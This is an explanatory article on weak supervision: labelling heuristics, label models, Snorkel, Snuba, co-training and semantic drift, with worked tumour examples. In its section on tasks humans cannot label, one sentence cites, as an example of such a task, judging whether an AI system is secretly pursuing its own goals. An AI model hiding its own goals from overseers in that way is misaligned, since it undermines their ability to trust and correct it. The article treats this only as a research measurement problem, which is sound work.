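# Automatically generated labelling heuristics as training signals for tasks humans cannot label

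## What a labelling heuristic is, and why one would generate it

A labelling heuristic, or labelling function, is a small rule or classifier that labels the examples it is confident about and abstains on the rest. Engineers combine the labels from many heuristics and train a larger model on them. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on easily obtained labels from imperfect sources instead of labels from trusted ones. At first people wrote the heuristics by hand. Since 2018, several systems have generated them automatically, usually from a few hundred labelled examples or fewer.

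Suppose a hospital has 10,000 images of tumours and wants a classifier that picks out the aggressive ones. Radiologists have labelled 200 of the images. Those 200 are the seed set, the small set of examples with trusted labels, and they are probably too few to train a neural network on raw pixels. But software can measure each tumour's area, perimeter and so on. Simple features like these are the primitives, and they are all that a heuristic may use. In the seed set the large tumours are mostly aggressive, while the small ones are a mixture. So a program proposes a rule: if the area is above 210, label the tumour aggressive; if it is below 150, abstain. (A rule that uses area alone has little to go on between those two numbers either, so take it to abstain there as well.)

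If 60 of the 200 tumours have an area above 210, and 54 of those 60 are aggressive, then the rule's coverage, the share of examples it labels, is 30 percent. Its accuracy, the share of those labels that are correct, is 90 percent. The 140 abstentions don't count against its accuracy. Lowering the upper threshold to 180 would raise the coverage and probably lower the accuracy, and every method for generating heuristics has to balance the two.

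### The pipeline

1. Experts label the seed set, and software computes the primitives for every image, labelled or not.
2. A generator searches for heuristics that do well on the seed set.
3. Each heuristic runs on each of the 9,800 unlabelled images. With n images and m heuristics, the output is a table of n rows and m columns, full of labels and abstentions.
4. A label model, which is a statistical model of the heuristics' behaviour, estimates how accurate each heuristic is from their agreements and disagreements. It then merges each row into one probabilistic label, such as "aggressive with probability 0.79".
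5. The end model, typically a neural network, trains on the raw images with the merged labels as its targets.

Steps 3 to 5 are standard whether a person or a program wrote the heuristics. In *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) also describe methods that train the label model and the end model together. They caution that "automatic" generators still need a small labelled set or some starting rules.

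Generating heuristics automatically is meant to spare experts the work of writing them, although writing them is already much less work than labelling by hand. In Snorkel, the best-known system for hand-written heuristics, users label no training data themselves (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019). A post from the Stanford AI Lab reports on a two-day workshop that compared teaching specialists to use Snorkel with having them spend the same time labelling by hand. With Snorkel they built models 2.8 times faster, and the models' predictive performance was 45.5 percent better on average. But specialists have to read through a good deal of data before they have ideas for rules, and they have to do it again for the next task. Varma and Ré (2018) designed Snuba to automate that work.

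A radiologist who writes a rule about area can draw on knowledge of tumours that the 200 images don't contain, while a generated rule is based only on the 200 labels. Label models commonly assume that every heuristic does better than chance. A blog summary of Varma and Ré's paper, *Snuba* (2019), notes that this assumption is reasonable for rules that people write but may be false for rules that a machine generates.

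### Notation

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, write a heuristic as a function λ that takes an example x to one of three values: −1, 0 or +1. Here +1 means aggressive, −1 means not aggressive, and 0 means abstain. If y is the true label, then

coverage = P(λ(x) ≠ 0)

accuracy = P(λ(x) = y, given that λ(x) ≠ 0)

A set of heuristics also has a coverage, the share of examples that at least one of them labels. "Accuracy" could mean three different numbers, so each has its own symbol.

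| Symbol | Meaning | What one needs to compute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α* | true accuracy on the unlabelled data | the true labels, which nobody has |
| α̂ | accuracy on the seed set | the seed labels |
| α̃ | the label model's estimate of α* | the heuristics' outputs on the unlabelled data |

For the area rule, α̂ is 0.9. This estimate comes from only 60 tumours, so α* could easily lie anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.95, even if the seed set is a random sample. The estimate is also probably too high, because the generator chose the threshold of 210 for how well it worked on these same tumours.

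Once the label model has estimated each heuristic's accuracy, the merging in step 4 is simple arithmetic. Suppose the area rule, with α̃ = 0.9, gives a tumour +1, and a second rule about smooth edges, with α̃ = 0.7, gives it −1. In the simplest model of Ratner and colleagues, the two classes are equally common and the heuristics err independently of each other within each class. The probability that the tumour is aggressive is then 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.79. An abstention would not change this probability, because the model assumes that each heuristic is equally likely to abstain in both classes. The area rule violates this assumption. It never outputs −1 and outputs +1 mostly for aggressive tumours, so its abstention is some evidence that a tumour is harmless. Methods for estimating accuracies without true labels go back at least to Dawid and Skene's 1979 method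 for estimating the error rates of observers.

### Why the end model can beat the heuristics that taught it

An end model trained on labels from heuristics can do better than the heuristics. Varma and Ré, in a passage that *Snuba* quotes, give two reasons for training one instead of just using the heuristics. The end model has to label the data that the heuristics leave unlabelled, and it uses the whole image or sentence instead of only the primitives. For example, if aggressive tumours also tend to have a certain texture, a rule about area can't use that, but a network trained on the rule's labels can, because the texture recurs in most of the images labelled "aggressive".

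A model trained on a heuristic's labels does not always improve on the heuristic. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a deliberately crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise abstains. An end model that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and is no use on reviews that contain neither word. To avoid this, they used a linear classifier on top of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent a text.

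Of the truly negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule got 11 percent wrong, and the end model got 4 percent wrong in the worst of five training runs. The end model did not improve on the rule for the truly positive reviews that the rule labelled, where the rule got 33 percent wrong and the end model got 35 percent wrong in its worst run. On reviews where the rule abstained, the end model's worst error was 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones. Guessing would be expected to get 50 percent wrong.

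Their explanation relies on neighbouring examples, which in this experiment are paraphrases. Many reviews that the rule gets wrong have paraphrases that it gets right. An end model that treats paraphrases alike can't reproduce the mistake without also contradicting the rule on those paraphrases, which training penalises. Let e be the rule's error rate within a class. The end model's true error is trivially at most its disagreement with the rule plus e. Their theorem replaces e with e(1 − 3c/2), where c measures how well correctly labelled examples connect to mislabelled ones, and adds a term for examples whose neighbours the end model treats differently. They measured c at about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. A tighter version of the bound was then 0.05 for negative reviews and 0.37 for positive ones, so the theory correctly identified the class that improved. The experiment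 used only one dataset and a two-word rule, and their measurement of c is approximate.

The 2016 guarantee for data programming can't explain the effect. It assumes that, given the heuristics' outputs, an example's other features add no information about its class. Lang and colleagues point out that if this were true, training an end model would bring no benefit.

The neighbour argument does not hold if the area rule is wrong about an entire type of tumour. The neighbours of each mislabelled image will then have the wrong label too, and the end model will learn the error.

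### What "cannot label" means

Sometimes each case is easy to label, but there are too many to label by hand, as with ten million product reviews. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, assembling and cleaning a large training set takes person-months or years. The labellers may also have to start over if the categories change, for example if someone decides that reviews can be neutral as well as positive or negative.

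With the tumour images, the problem is instead that there are too few experts. According to Ratner and colleagues, ordinary supervised training needs on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples to get the expected loss down to ε, so halving ε takes about four times as many hours from the radiologists. Under its assumptions, and with a fixed number of heuristics, data programming needs similar growth in unlabelled images, which are easy to obtain.

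Some tasks are beyond any person's ability to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". One of its examples is deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. More money would buy more correct labels for product reviews or tumours, but for these tasks the extra labels would contain the same error. The seed labels for generated heuristics also come from these flawed judges, so α̂ measures agreement with the judges, and a heuristic that copies their shared mistake gets a perfect score.

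Most published tests of these methods use tasks with too many cases or too few experts for people to label everything. This is unsurprising because scoring a method requires true labels for a test set, and the convenient way to get them is to take a task that people can label and hide most of the labels. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins for tasks that people cannot label: tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and research problems whose answers were published after a model's training cutoff.

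### Where the seed labels could come from

If nobody can judge the cases that matter, one option is to take the seed set from easier cases. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, give some reason to doubt that this works. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using the recorded results of thousands of language models, and sorted each benchmark into ten bins. Then they trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between adjacent bins and weakened with distance. Across a wide gap, training sometimes left a model worse than it was before. These results come from fine-tuning language models, and a heuristic such as a rule about tumour area might transfer better or worse. The study also found that difficulty for people and difficulty for models correlate weakly in most of the benchmarks,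 so the cases people find easy may not be the ones in the bottom bins. Nobody can check directly whether the transfer worked, because that would require judging the hard cases.

Another option is to wait for the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 forecasting questions whose outcomes had since become known, withholding all news published after the date of each forecast. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) fell by 27 percent, from 0.247 to 0.179. No one could have supplied those labels on the day of the forecast. The equivalent for tumours is to follow patients for some years and see whose cancer spreads, though treatment also affects whether it does. Many questions, however, never resolve. Turtel and colleagues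 had a second language model read the later news to determine outcomes, and they discarded the questions it couldn't settle with high confidence.

The remaining option is to investigate a few cases at great expense, for example with a biopsy or a panel of specialists who spend a week on one file. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends several raters when the label is subjective. Ideally, the raters don't know the automated labels being tested or what the researchers expect to find.

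Partial answers can make a limited labelling budget go further. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no single specialist can answer, but where specialists can rule out answers in their own field, as a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. The method picks one of K possible answers at random and asks the specialist in that answer whether it is correct. If a classifier avoids the ruled-out answer on a share q of the questions, then (K − 1)q − (K − 2) is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. With four options and a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time, 3.5 ruled-out answers are as informative as one full label for this estimate. The method depends on each specialist being reliable about their own field and on the question dividing neatly among fields.

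Easy cases and resolved cases are not a random sample of the cases one cares about, so α̂ may estimate accuracy well for the former but not for the latter. One can choose cases for costly investigation at random, but there will be few of them, so α̂ will be noisy. The labels generated by the area rule can be trusted only if the radiologists are right about the 200 tumours and large tumours among the other 9,800 are aggressive about as often as large tumours in the seed set. It is much harder to be sure of this second condition when the unlabelled examples are outputs of the model that is learning from the labels, rather than a fixed archive of images.

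## From seed rules to estimated accuracies, 1995 to 2017

Many early methods for learning labelling rules from a few examples come from language research, where unlabelled text is easy to collect but slow to label by hand. These methods had no label model. A program learned new rules from the labels its earlier rules had produced, and measured each rule's accuracy against those labels, which might be wrong. Data programming, introduced in 2016, instead estimates accuracy from how often separate rules agree. Both approaches become less reliable when the rules make the same mistakes.

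### Growing rules from two seed words

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) presented a way to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. The method assumes that nearby words usually indicate the meaning and that a word rarely changes its meaning within a document. Yarowsky checked the second assumption on 37,232 hand-labelled examples of ten words. When a word appeared more than once in a document, its occurrences had the document's majority meaning 99.8 percent of the time.

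For 7,538 occurrences of "plant", the method worked like this:

1. Choose a seed word for each meaning, here "life" and "manufacturing", and label the occurrences that have a seed word nearby. This produced 82 living plants and 106 factories, and left 98 percent of the occurrences unlabelled.
2. Learn a ranked list of rules from the labelled occurrences. Each rule links one clue to one meaning, such as "animal" nearby to living plants or "equipment" nearby to factories. A rule's rank depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two meanings, given the clue.
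3. Apply the list to every occurrence, using only the highest-ranked rule that matches. Keep the label if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise leave the occurrence unlabelled.
4. Optionally, use the other occurrences in the same document to fill in missing labels and correct stray ones.
5. Learn a new list from the enlarged set, and repeat until the unlabelled remainder stops changing.

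Each rule is a labelling heuristic that abstains when its clue is missing. The method uses only the top matching rule, so it never counts related clues, such as "animal" and "species", as separate evidence. By the end, clues such as "plant growth" and a nearby "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list.

Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words. Always choosing a word's more common meaning would have been right 63.9 percent of the time on average, and the same kind of rule list trained on hand labels was right 96.1 percent of the time. Starting from two seed words, the new method reached 90.6 percent. With seeds from dictionary definitions it reached 94.8 percent, and using the document regularity in every round raised this to 96.5 percent. The comparison with the hand-trained list slightly favors the new method, because that list did not use the document regularity. Without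 that regularity, the new method's best result was 95.5 percent, with seeds that a person had picked from a computer-generated list.

The choice of seeds can greatly affect accuracy. For "sake" (a benefit or a drink), two seed words gave 59.6 percent accuracy, below the 82.8 percent from always choosing the more common meaning. Seeds taken from a dictionary gave 95.8 percent.

The method can undo some of its mistakes. An occurrence loses its label if new rules push its probability below the threshold, and it may get a different label later. But a strong clue can become entrenched as evidence for the wrong meaning. To make this less likely, Yarowsky occasionally widened the window of neighbouring words and randomly varied the threshold.

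### Two views of the same example

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) explained theoretically when this kind of learning should work. In co-training, every example has two "views", either of which would be enough to classify it. A university web page, for instance, has the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. If a link contains "my advisor", the page is probably a faculty member's. A classifier that uses only links can therefore label pages for a classifier that uses only page text, and vice versa. Yarowsky's method roughly fits this scheme, with the document as one view and the neighbouring words as the other.

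Their main theorem assumes that the two views are conditionally independent, meaning that, given an example's class, one view provides no further information about the other. In symbols, P(x₁ given x₂ and y) = P(x₁ given y), where x₁ and x₂ are the views and y is the class.

Suppose a crude rule about links picks out course home pages but is often wrong. If, among pages of the same class, its mistakes are unrelated to the words on the page, then a classifier that learns from page text can treat them as random label flips and average them out given enough pages. A rule that is only slightly informative is therefore enough to start training the text classifier on unlabelled pages, as long as that classifier is of a type that can learn despite random label noise. But if the rule is wrong about all physics courses, for example, its mistakes do depend on the words, and the text classifier will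 learn them.

Blum and Mitchell doubted their own assumption. They pointed out that if it holds, the two views always agree under very few labellings of the pages: the correct one, its reverse, and any that gives every page the same label. It would be surprising if this were true of real web pages.

Their experiment started with 12 labelled pages, of which three were course home pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier took a pool of about 75 pages and labelled the one it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. Both classifiers then trained on the enlarged set. The error rate of the two classifiers combined was 5.0 percent, against 11.1 percent when they trained on the 12 pages alone. The link classifier's own error rate fell only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.6 percent. These figures are averages over five random splits of one dataset.

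The next year, Collins and Singer, in *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification*, applied the idea to sorting names into people, organisations and locations. They began with seven rules, such as "any name containing 'Mr.' is a person", and about 89,000 unlabelled names from the *New York Times*. The two views were the spelling of a name and its context. In "Mr. Cooper, a vice president", both "Mr." and "president" indicate a person. Their program used spelling rules to label names, learned context rules from those labels, used the context rules to label names again, and so on. Names that matched no rule stayed unlabelled.

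Unlike Yarowsky's method, the program kept the views separate, and it was more cautious about adding rules. It added at most five rules of each type per class in the first round, ten in the second, and so on, and a rule had to match the current labels at least 95 percent of the time.

On 877 hand-labelled names, the program was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for the core of Yarowsky's method. Adding only the caution to Yarowsky's method raised its accuracy to 91.2 percent, so separating the views added about 0.1 percentage points. Collins and Singer still considered the separation more important, mainly because it made theoretical analysis possible, and described the caution as a relatively minor change.

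Collins and Singer also tried an algorithm that directly rewards two classifiers for agreeing on unlabelled names. At first they let it use a feature that every name has. The classifiers then stopped abstaining and agreed by giving almost every name the same label, one of the useless solutions that Blum and Mitchell had identified. Collins and Singer removed the feature.

### Semantic drift

When a program learns from its own labels, an early mistake can produce a bad rule, which then produces more mistakes. Researchers call this semantic drift, and they have measured something close to it in the long-running system NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner.

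*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, a system that was given 123 categories, such as cities, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays, each with 10 to 15 seed examples. Four programs proposed facts using different evidence, such as sentence patterns, lists on web pages, or the form of a phrase. NELL accepted a fact if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. The accepted facts became training examples for the next round.

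In 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 facts, of which an estimated 74 percent were true. Precision, the share of accepted facts that are true, fell from 90 percent for facts accepted in the first third of the 66 rounds to 71 percent in the second third and 57 percent in the last. People judged only 100 facts from each third, so each figure could easily be several points off, but the fall is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

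Drift accounts for only part of this. Carlson and colleagues note that NELL found the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed better rules just to keep precision level. But they also traced how particular mistakes caused others. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods, and from this it learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which appears in text about web browsers. The pattern led it to propose "persistent cookies" as a baked good, and NELL accepted the proposal because a second program gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies".

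NELL's design was supposed to prevent this. If two programs each err on 10 percent of cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent. But here both programs had learned from the same word, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

NELL's precision fell in some categories but not others. In samples of 25 facts from each period, every item accepted as a record label was correct, while precision for card games fell from 40 percent to 20 percent to zero. The number of accepted card games rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last because NELL was taking them from casino spam. Unlike Yarowsky's method, which could take back a label, NELL could not withdraw a fact it had accepted. However, its mistakes did not alter the web pages it read, whereas a model that trains on its own outputs also changes its data.

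### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Data programming avoids this loop by using fixed rules written by people, so no rule is learned from another rule's labels. The remaining problem is deciding how much to trust each rule.

Before 2016, Ratner and colleagues had handled disagreements between rules by putting the rules in a fixed order and using the first one that gave a label. Tuning such a list often took an expert weeks or more. In data programming, the label model estimates each rule's accuracy from the votes alone, which takes only a few lines of algebra in the simplest case.

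Suppose three heuristics vote +1 or −1 on every tumour. Assume that the two classes are equally common, that heuristic i is right with probability αᵢ whichever class the tumour belongs to, and that within each class the heuristics err independently. Let y be the true label, and let E stand for the average over all tumours. The product λᵢy is +1 when heuristic i is right and −1 when it is wrong, so

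E[λᵢy] = αᵢ − (1 − αᵢ) = 2αᵢ − 1

Nobody can compute this average directly, because it involves the true labels. But y² is always 1, so λᵢλⱼ is the same as (λᵢy)(λⱼy). Since the errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[λᵢλⱼ] = (2αᵢ − 1)(2αⱼ − 1)

The left-hand side can be computed without true labels. It equals A − (1 − A), or 2A − 1, where A is the share of tumours on which the two heuristics agree.

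With two heuristics there is one equation and two unknowns. Agreement on 82 percent of tumours would fit two accuracies of 0.9, but it would also fit accuracies of 1.0 and 0.82. With three heuristics there are three equations. Write aᵢ for 2αᵢ − 1 and cᵢⱼ for E[λᵢλⱼ]. Multiplying the two equations that contain a₁ and dividing by the third gives

a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

If every pair agrees on 82 percent of the tumours, every c is 0.64. Then a₁² is also 0.64, so a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and α₁ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The same goes for the other two heuristics. Because each pair agrees more often than it disagrees, the three α values must be either all 0.9 or all 0.1.

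The estimates can be sensitive to small errors in the measured agreement. If the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of the tumours. Measuring the last figure as 60 percent would raise the estimate for the best heuristic from 0.90 to 0.94.

With more heuristics, Ratner and colleagues use maximum likelihood to search for the accuracies and coverages that make the observed table of votes most probable. For each row, they add the probabilities of the votes under both possible true labels.

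### Choosing between 0.9 and 0.1

More unlabelled tumours won't help choose between the two solutions, because three heuristics that are right 90 percent of the time produce votes with the same statistics as three that are wrong 90 percent of the time. Swapping the names of the two classes turns one case into the other, and the names appear nowhere in the votes. Blum and Mitchell found the same reversed labelling in co-training.

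So the choice requires information from outside the votes, and label models usually make it by assuming that heuristics do better than chance. In the example, assuming this about one of the three is enough, since the other two must be on the same side of chance. If the classes were unequal, outside knowledge of their proportions would also work. For example, if only a fifth of tumours were known to be aggressive, the average vote would be enough to make the choice, because accurate heuristics would mostly vote −1.

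A few trusted labels would also show whether a heuristic is mostly right or mostly wrong. If its accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, checking it on five randomly chosen tumours and going with the majority identifies the correct accuracy about 99 percent of the time. Snuba has such labels in its seed set and includes a test for heuristics that do worse than chance.

The main theorem in the 2016 paper assumes that every heuristic has an accuracy between 0.8 and 0.9 and a coverage between 0.3 and 0.5, which is much stronger than assuming that heuristics are better than chance. Ratner and colleagues call these ranges arbitrary but roughly consistent with the rules their users wrote. Given the accuracy range, guessing 0.85 for every heuristic, without looking at any data, gives an error of at most 0.05. By their formula, about 40 million unlabelled examples are enough to reduce the typical error to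 0.01 with 2,000 heuristics, though fewer may well do. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data than for deciding how many images to collect.

### Shared errors pass for accuracy

The algebra treats any agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy. Suppose two rules, one using a tumour's area and the other its perimeter, always vote the same way because both measure size, and each is right 70 percent of the time. A third rule, based on the tumour's edges, errs independently of them and is right 90 percent of the time. The two size rules agree on every tumour, while each agrees with the edge rule on 66 percent. The formula therefore estimates an accuracy of 100 percent for each size rule and only 66 percent for the edge rule, even though the edge rule is the most accurate.

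Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example in their paper on Snorkel, the system that put data programming into practice. Five of the example's ten heuristics always vote the same way and are right half the time. The other five err independently and are right 99 percent of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100 percent and that of the other five at 50 percent. The model can fit only one group as accurate, and the first group fits better because its members always agree, while any two of the other five agree on only 98 percent of examples.

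In the 2016 version, users could specify relationships between heuristics in the label model, for example by marking two heuristics as similar or one as a correction of another. Users of early versions of Snorkel struggled with this, because the relationships changed every time they edited a rule. So Snorkel looks for pairs of heuristics whose votes are more correlated than the true label would explain, and adds a term to the label model for each pair.

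Modelling correlations between rules can help a lot when many people write overlapping ones. Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 heuristics that study participants had written to find married couples in news articles. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that a system finds. When the label model included correlations, the pooled heuristics scored 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the label model of the best individual participant.

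The search relies on some heuristics not sharing the error. If every heuristic mistakes the same harmless kind of tumour for an aggressive one, the votes look the same as if the heuristics were right.

### Abstentions and the noise-aware loss

Real heuristics usually abstain on most examples. In the simple model of Ratner and colleagues, a heuristic has a coverage β and an accuracy α. On any example it abstains with probability 1 − β, gives the right label with probability βα, and gives the wrong one with probability β(1 − α). Coverage is easy to estimate by counting the examples the heuristic labels. The algebra above still works for estimating accuracy if one measures agreement only on the examples that both heuristics label.

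Two heuristics may label very few of the same images. If each covers 5 percent of 9,800 images, independently of the other, they will overlap on about 25, and an agreement rate based on 25 images could easily be off by 15 points. If each covers 30 percent, they will overlap on about 880.

The overlap may also differ greatly from what the simple model predicts. One of the 2016 tasks was to find interactions between genes in scientific papers, using seven heuristics that together covered 7.7 percent of the examples. Only 0.35 percent of all examples got more than one label, and 0.32 percent got conflicting labels. The heuristics therefore disagreed on about nine tenths of their overlap, although in the simple model heuristics that beat chance should agree more than half the time. A likely reason is that many rules vote in only one direction. The area rule never votes −1, so when it and a rule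 that never votes +1 both vote on an example, they must disagree. A more general model in the same paper lets a heuristic behave differently for each class.

On this task, data programming still raised F1 by 3.6 to 4.9 points over the fixed order with the same seven heuristics, depending on the end model's features. On the other two tasks in that comparison, the gain was between 0.5 and 3.1 points.

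The end model then has to learn from labels such as "aggressive with probability 0.79". The noise-aware loss does this by averaging over the two possible labels. If p is the merged probability and ℓ is the ordinary loss, then the loss for one example is

p × ℓ(output, +1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(output, −1)

Ratner and colleagues use the logistic loss, whose expected value is smallest when the end model also gives the tumour a probability of p. Rounding 0.79 up to 1 would push the end model towards certainty on an example where the heuristics disagreed.

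To test how much the estimated accuracies contribute, Ratner and colleagues trained the same end models in Snorkel on the label model's probabilities and on a plain average of the votes. The probabilities gave better results on all six tasks, by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. Ratner and colleagues also worked out when weighting the votes can matter. If most examples get one vote or none, there are few conflicts to resolve, and if examples get very many votes, the majority is nearly always right. Weighting helps most between these extremes, so Snorkel computes an upper bound on the benefit and uses a majority vote when the bound is small.

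### Snorkel's results

Snorkel appeared in 2017, with a journal version in 2019. Ratner and colleagues tested it on four tasks that involved finding facts in text. For three, the baseline was distant supervision, which labels text by matching it against an existing database. The fourth task used health records, for which no database was suitable, so the baseline was an earlier set of text patterns. The figures in the table are F1 scores.

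| Task | Baseline | Snorkel's label model | Snorkel's end model | Model trained on hand labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical reactions in abstracts | 17.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 | not available |
| Pain in health records | 72.2 | 74.9 | 81.4 | not available |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 29.4 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 15.4 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 132 percent over the baselines, but most of that comes from the two tasks where the baseline scored below 20. The comparison with hand labels is more impressive, because Snorkel was only two points behind on one task and level on the other. On three tasks the end model did better than the label model whose output it was trained on, largely because it found cases that the heuristics had missed. On the married couples task it did about three points worse.

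Two further tasks used heuristics on one kind of data to train a model on another. For chest X-rays, the heuristics used the radiologists' written reports, while the final model used only the images. The model's AUC, the chance of ranking a random abnormal image above a random normal one, was 72.0 percent, compared with 76.2 percent with hand labels. For tweets about the weather, each of 102 crowd workers counted as one heuristic. A text model trained on their merged votes was right 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent with hand labels.

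Snorkel did use some trusted labels. The researchers chose the end models' settings on labelled development sets, which had between 63 and 2,796 examples.

Adding unlabelled data helped, as the theory predicts. On the health records, increasing the number of unlabelled documents from 100 to 50,000 raised F1 by 8.1 points with no change to the heuristics.

Ratner and colleagues compared Snorkel with hand labelling in a workshop for 15 biomedical researchers, all of whom could program in Python. After instruction, the participants had 2.5 hours in total to write heuristics for the married-couples task, with a small labelled set to check them on. Ratner and colleagues simulated hand labelling with labels from crowd workers instead of having participants label data. The crowd workers took about 10 seconds per label, so 2,500 labels represented seven hours of work.

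The reported speed-up of 2.8 times is seven hours divided by 2.5, and leaves out the time participants spent learning to use Snorkel. The reported improvement of 45.5 percent compares an average F1 of 30.4 for the participants with 20.9 for models trained on 2,500 hand labels. About 8 percent of the pairs of people in this dataset were married couples, so 2,500 random labels would include only about 200 positive examples, which makes hand labelling look worse than it would on a balanced task. Recognising a married couple in a news article takes no biomedical training, so the study provides little evidence of how well rules capture expert knowledge.

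Results also varied widely between participants. Of the 14 with reported scores, eight matched or beat the hand-labelled models. The best scored 48.7 and the worst 12.0, while the researchers' own heuristics led to a score of 54.2. Participants with low scores tended to write few rules that covered negative examples, which people find harder to think of. The median participant wrote ten rules, and the median rule was two lines of Python.

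## Snuba, 2018: generating heuristics that know when to abstain

Specialists who write heuristics by hand tend to follow a routine. A radiologist picks a measurement, such as a tumour's area, and adjusts a threshold until the rule gives sensible labels. Each rule handles only some of the cases, so the radiologist keeps adding rules for the rest until they run out of ideas. Fast Forward Labs' *Automating Weak Supervision* (2019) describes Snuba as an attempt to automate this routine. Snuba generates its heuristics in under five minutes.

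### One round of the algorithm

Snuba builds its set of heuristics one round at a time, using three components: a synthesiser, a pruner and a verifier.

1. The synthesiser fits a small classifier to each small group of primitives, using seed examples, and gives each classifier a threshold for abstaining. These are the candidates.
2. The pruner picks one candidate and adds it to the set.
3. Snuba's verifier fits a label model to the votes of the chosen heuristics on the unlabelled data. It then uses that label model to compute a merged label for each seed example.
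4. Seed examples whose merged label has a probability near 0.5 go back to the synthesiser, which fits the next round's candidates to them.

The loop ends when no low-confidence seed examples remain, or when a statistical test suggests that the label model has misjudged the heuristics.

In the tumour example, the first round might produce the rule about area. That rule gives little information about small tumours, so many of those in the seed set go into the second round, which looks for a primitive that separates them, perhaps the smoothness of the edge.

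The candidates come in three types, and users can add other types. A decision stump, which is a decision tree with very few levels, splits the seed examples at a threshold. Its probability that a new tumour is aggressive is the share of aggressive examples on that tumour's side of the split. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the primitives into a probability. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new tumour with the most similar labelled ones, and its confidence falls as their distance from the new tumour increases.

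The synthesiser tries every combination of primitives up to some size, so there can be many candidates. Ten primitives give 10 candidates that use one primitive each, and 385 that use between one and four. In Varma and Ré's experiments, image heuristics used at most four primitives and text heuristics used one, typically the presence of a word.

Step 4 selects the seed examples that the heuristics label with low confidence, although Snuba has the true labels and could select the ones it gets wrong. The reasoning is that unlabelled examples similar to the low-confidence ones probably also lack a confident label. But if the heuristics confidently mislabel a tumour in the seed set, step 4 doesn't select it, so later rounds don't concentrate on that kind of mistake.

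The number of seed labels also never grows. Fast Forward Labs compares Snuba with active learning, in which a program selects difficult examples for people to label. Snuba selects difficult examples too, but it has only the seed labels to learn from.

### Choosing the abstention threshold

Each candidate gives an example a probability p of belonging to the class +1. Snuba converts this to a vote with a threshold β between 0 and 0.5:

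- vote +1 if p is above 0.5 + β
- vote −1 if p is below 0.5 − β
- otherwise abstain

A larger β means more abstentions. Snuba tries equally spaced values of β and keeps the one with the highest F1 on the seed set. The documentation for *Reef*, the public code for Snuba, describes the same procedure.

F1 here is not quite the usual measure. Let N be the number of seed examples, L the number that the heuristic labels, and C the number it labels correctly. Varma and Ré define precision as C/L, which is what the earlier sections called accuracy, and recall as C/N. Correct labels of both classes count. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

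F1 = 2 × (C/L) × (C/N) / (C/L + C/N) = 2C / (L + N)

Suppose there are 100 seed examples and three values of β to choose from.

| β | Labelled (L) | Correct (C) | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 72 | 85% | 0.778 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 63 | 90% | 0.741 |

Snuba would choose 0.1, because the 15 extra abstentions at 0.2 lower F1 more than the added accuracy raises it. A user who wanted labels at least 90 percent accurate would choose 0.2.

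### Why F1 rarely favours abstaining

The formula shows exactly when an abstention pays. Suppose a heuristic currently labels L examples and gets C right, and lowering β would make it label k more, of which it would get c right. F1 goes up if

2(C + c) / (L + k + N) > 2C / (L + N)

which simplifies to

c/k > C / (L + N) = F1/2

So labelling another example raises the expected F1 whenever the chance of labelling it correctly is more than half the current F1. In the table, moving from β = 0.2 to β = 0.1 adds 15 labels, of which 9 (60 percent) are right. That is well above half the current F1 of 0.741, so F1 rises to 0.778. Moving on to β = 0 adds 15 more labels, but only 3 (20 percent) are right. That is below half of 0.778, so F1 falls.

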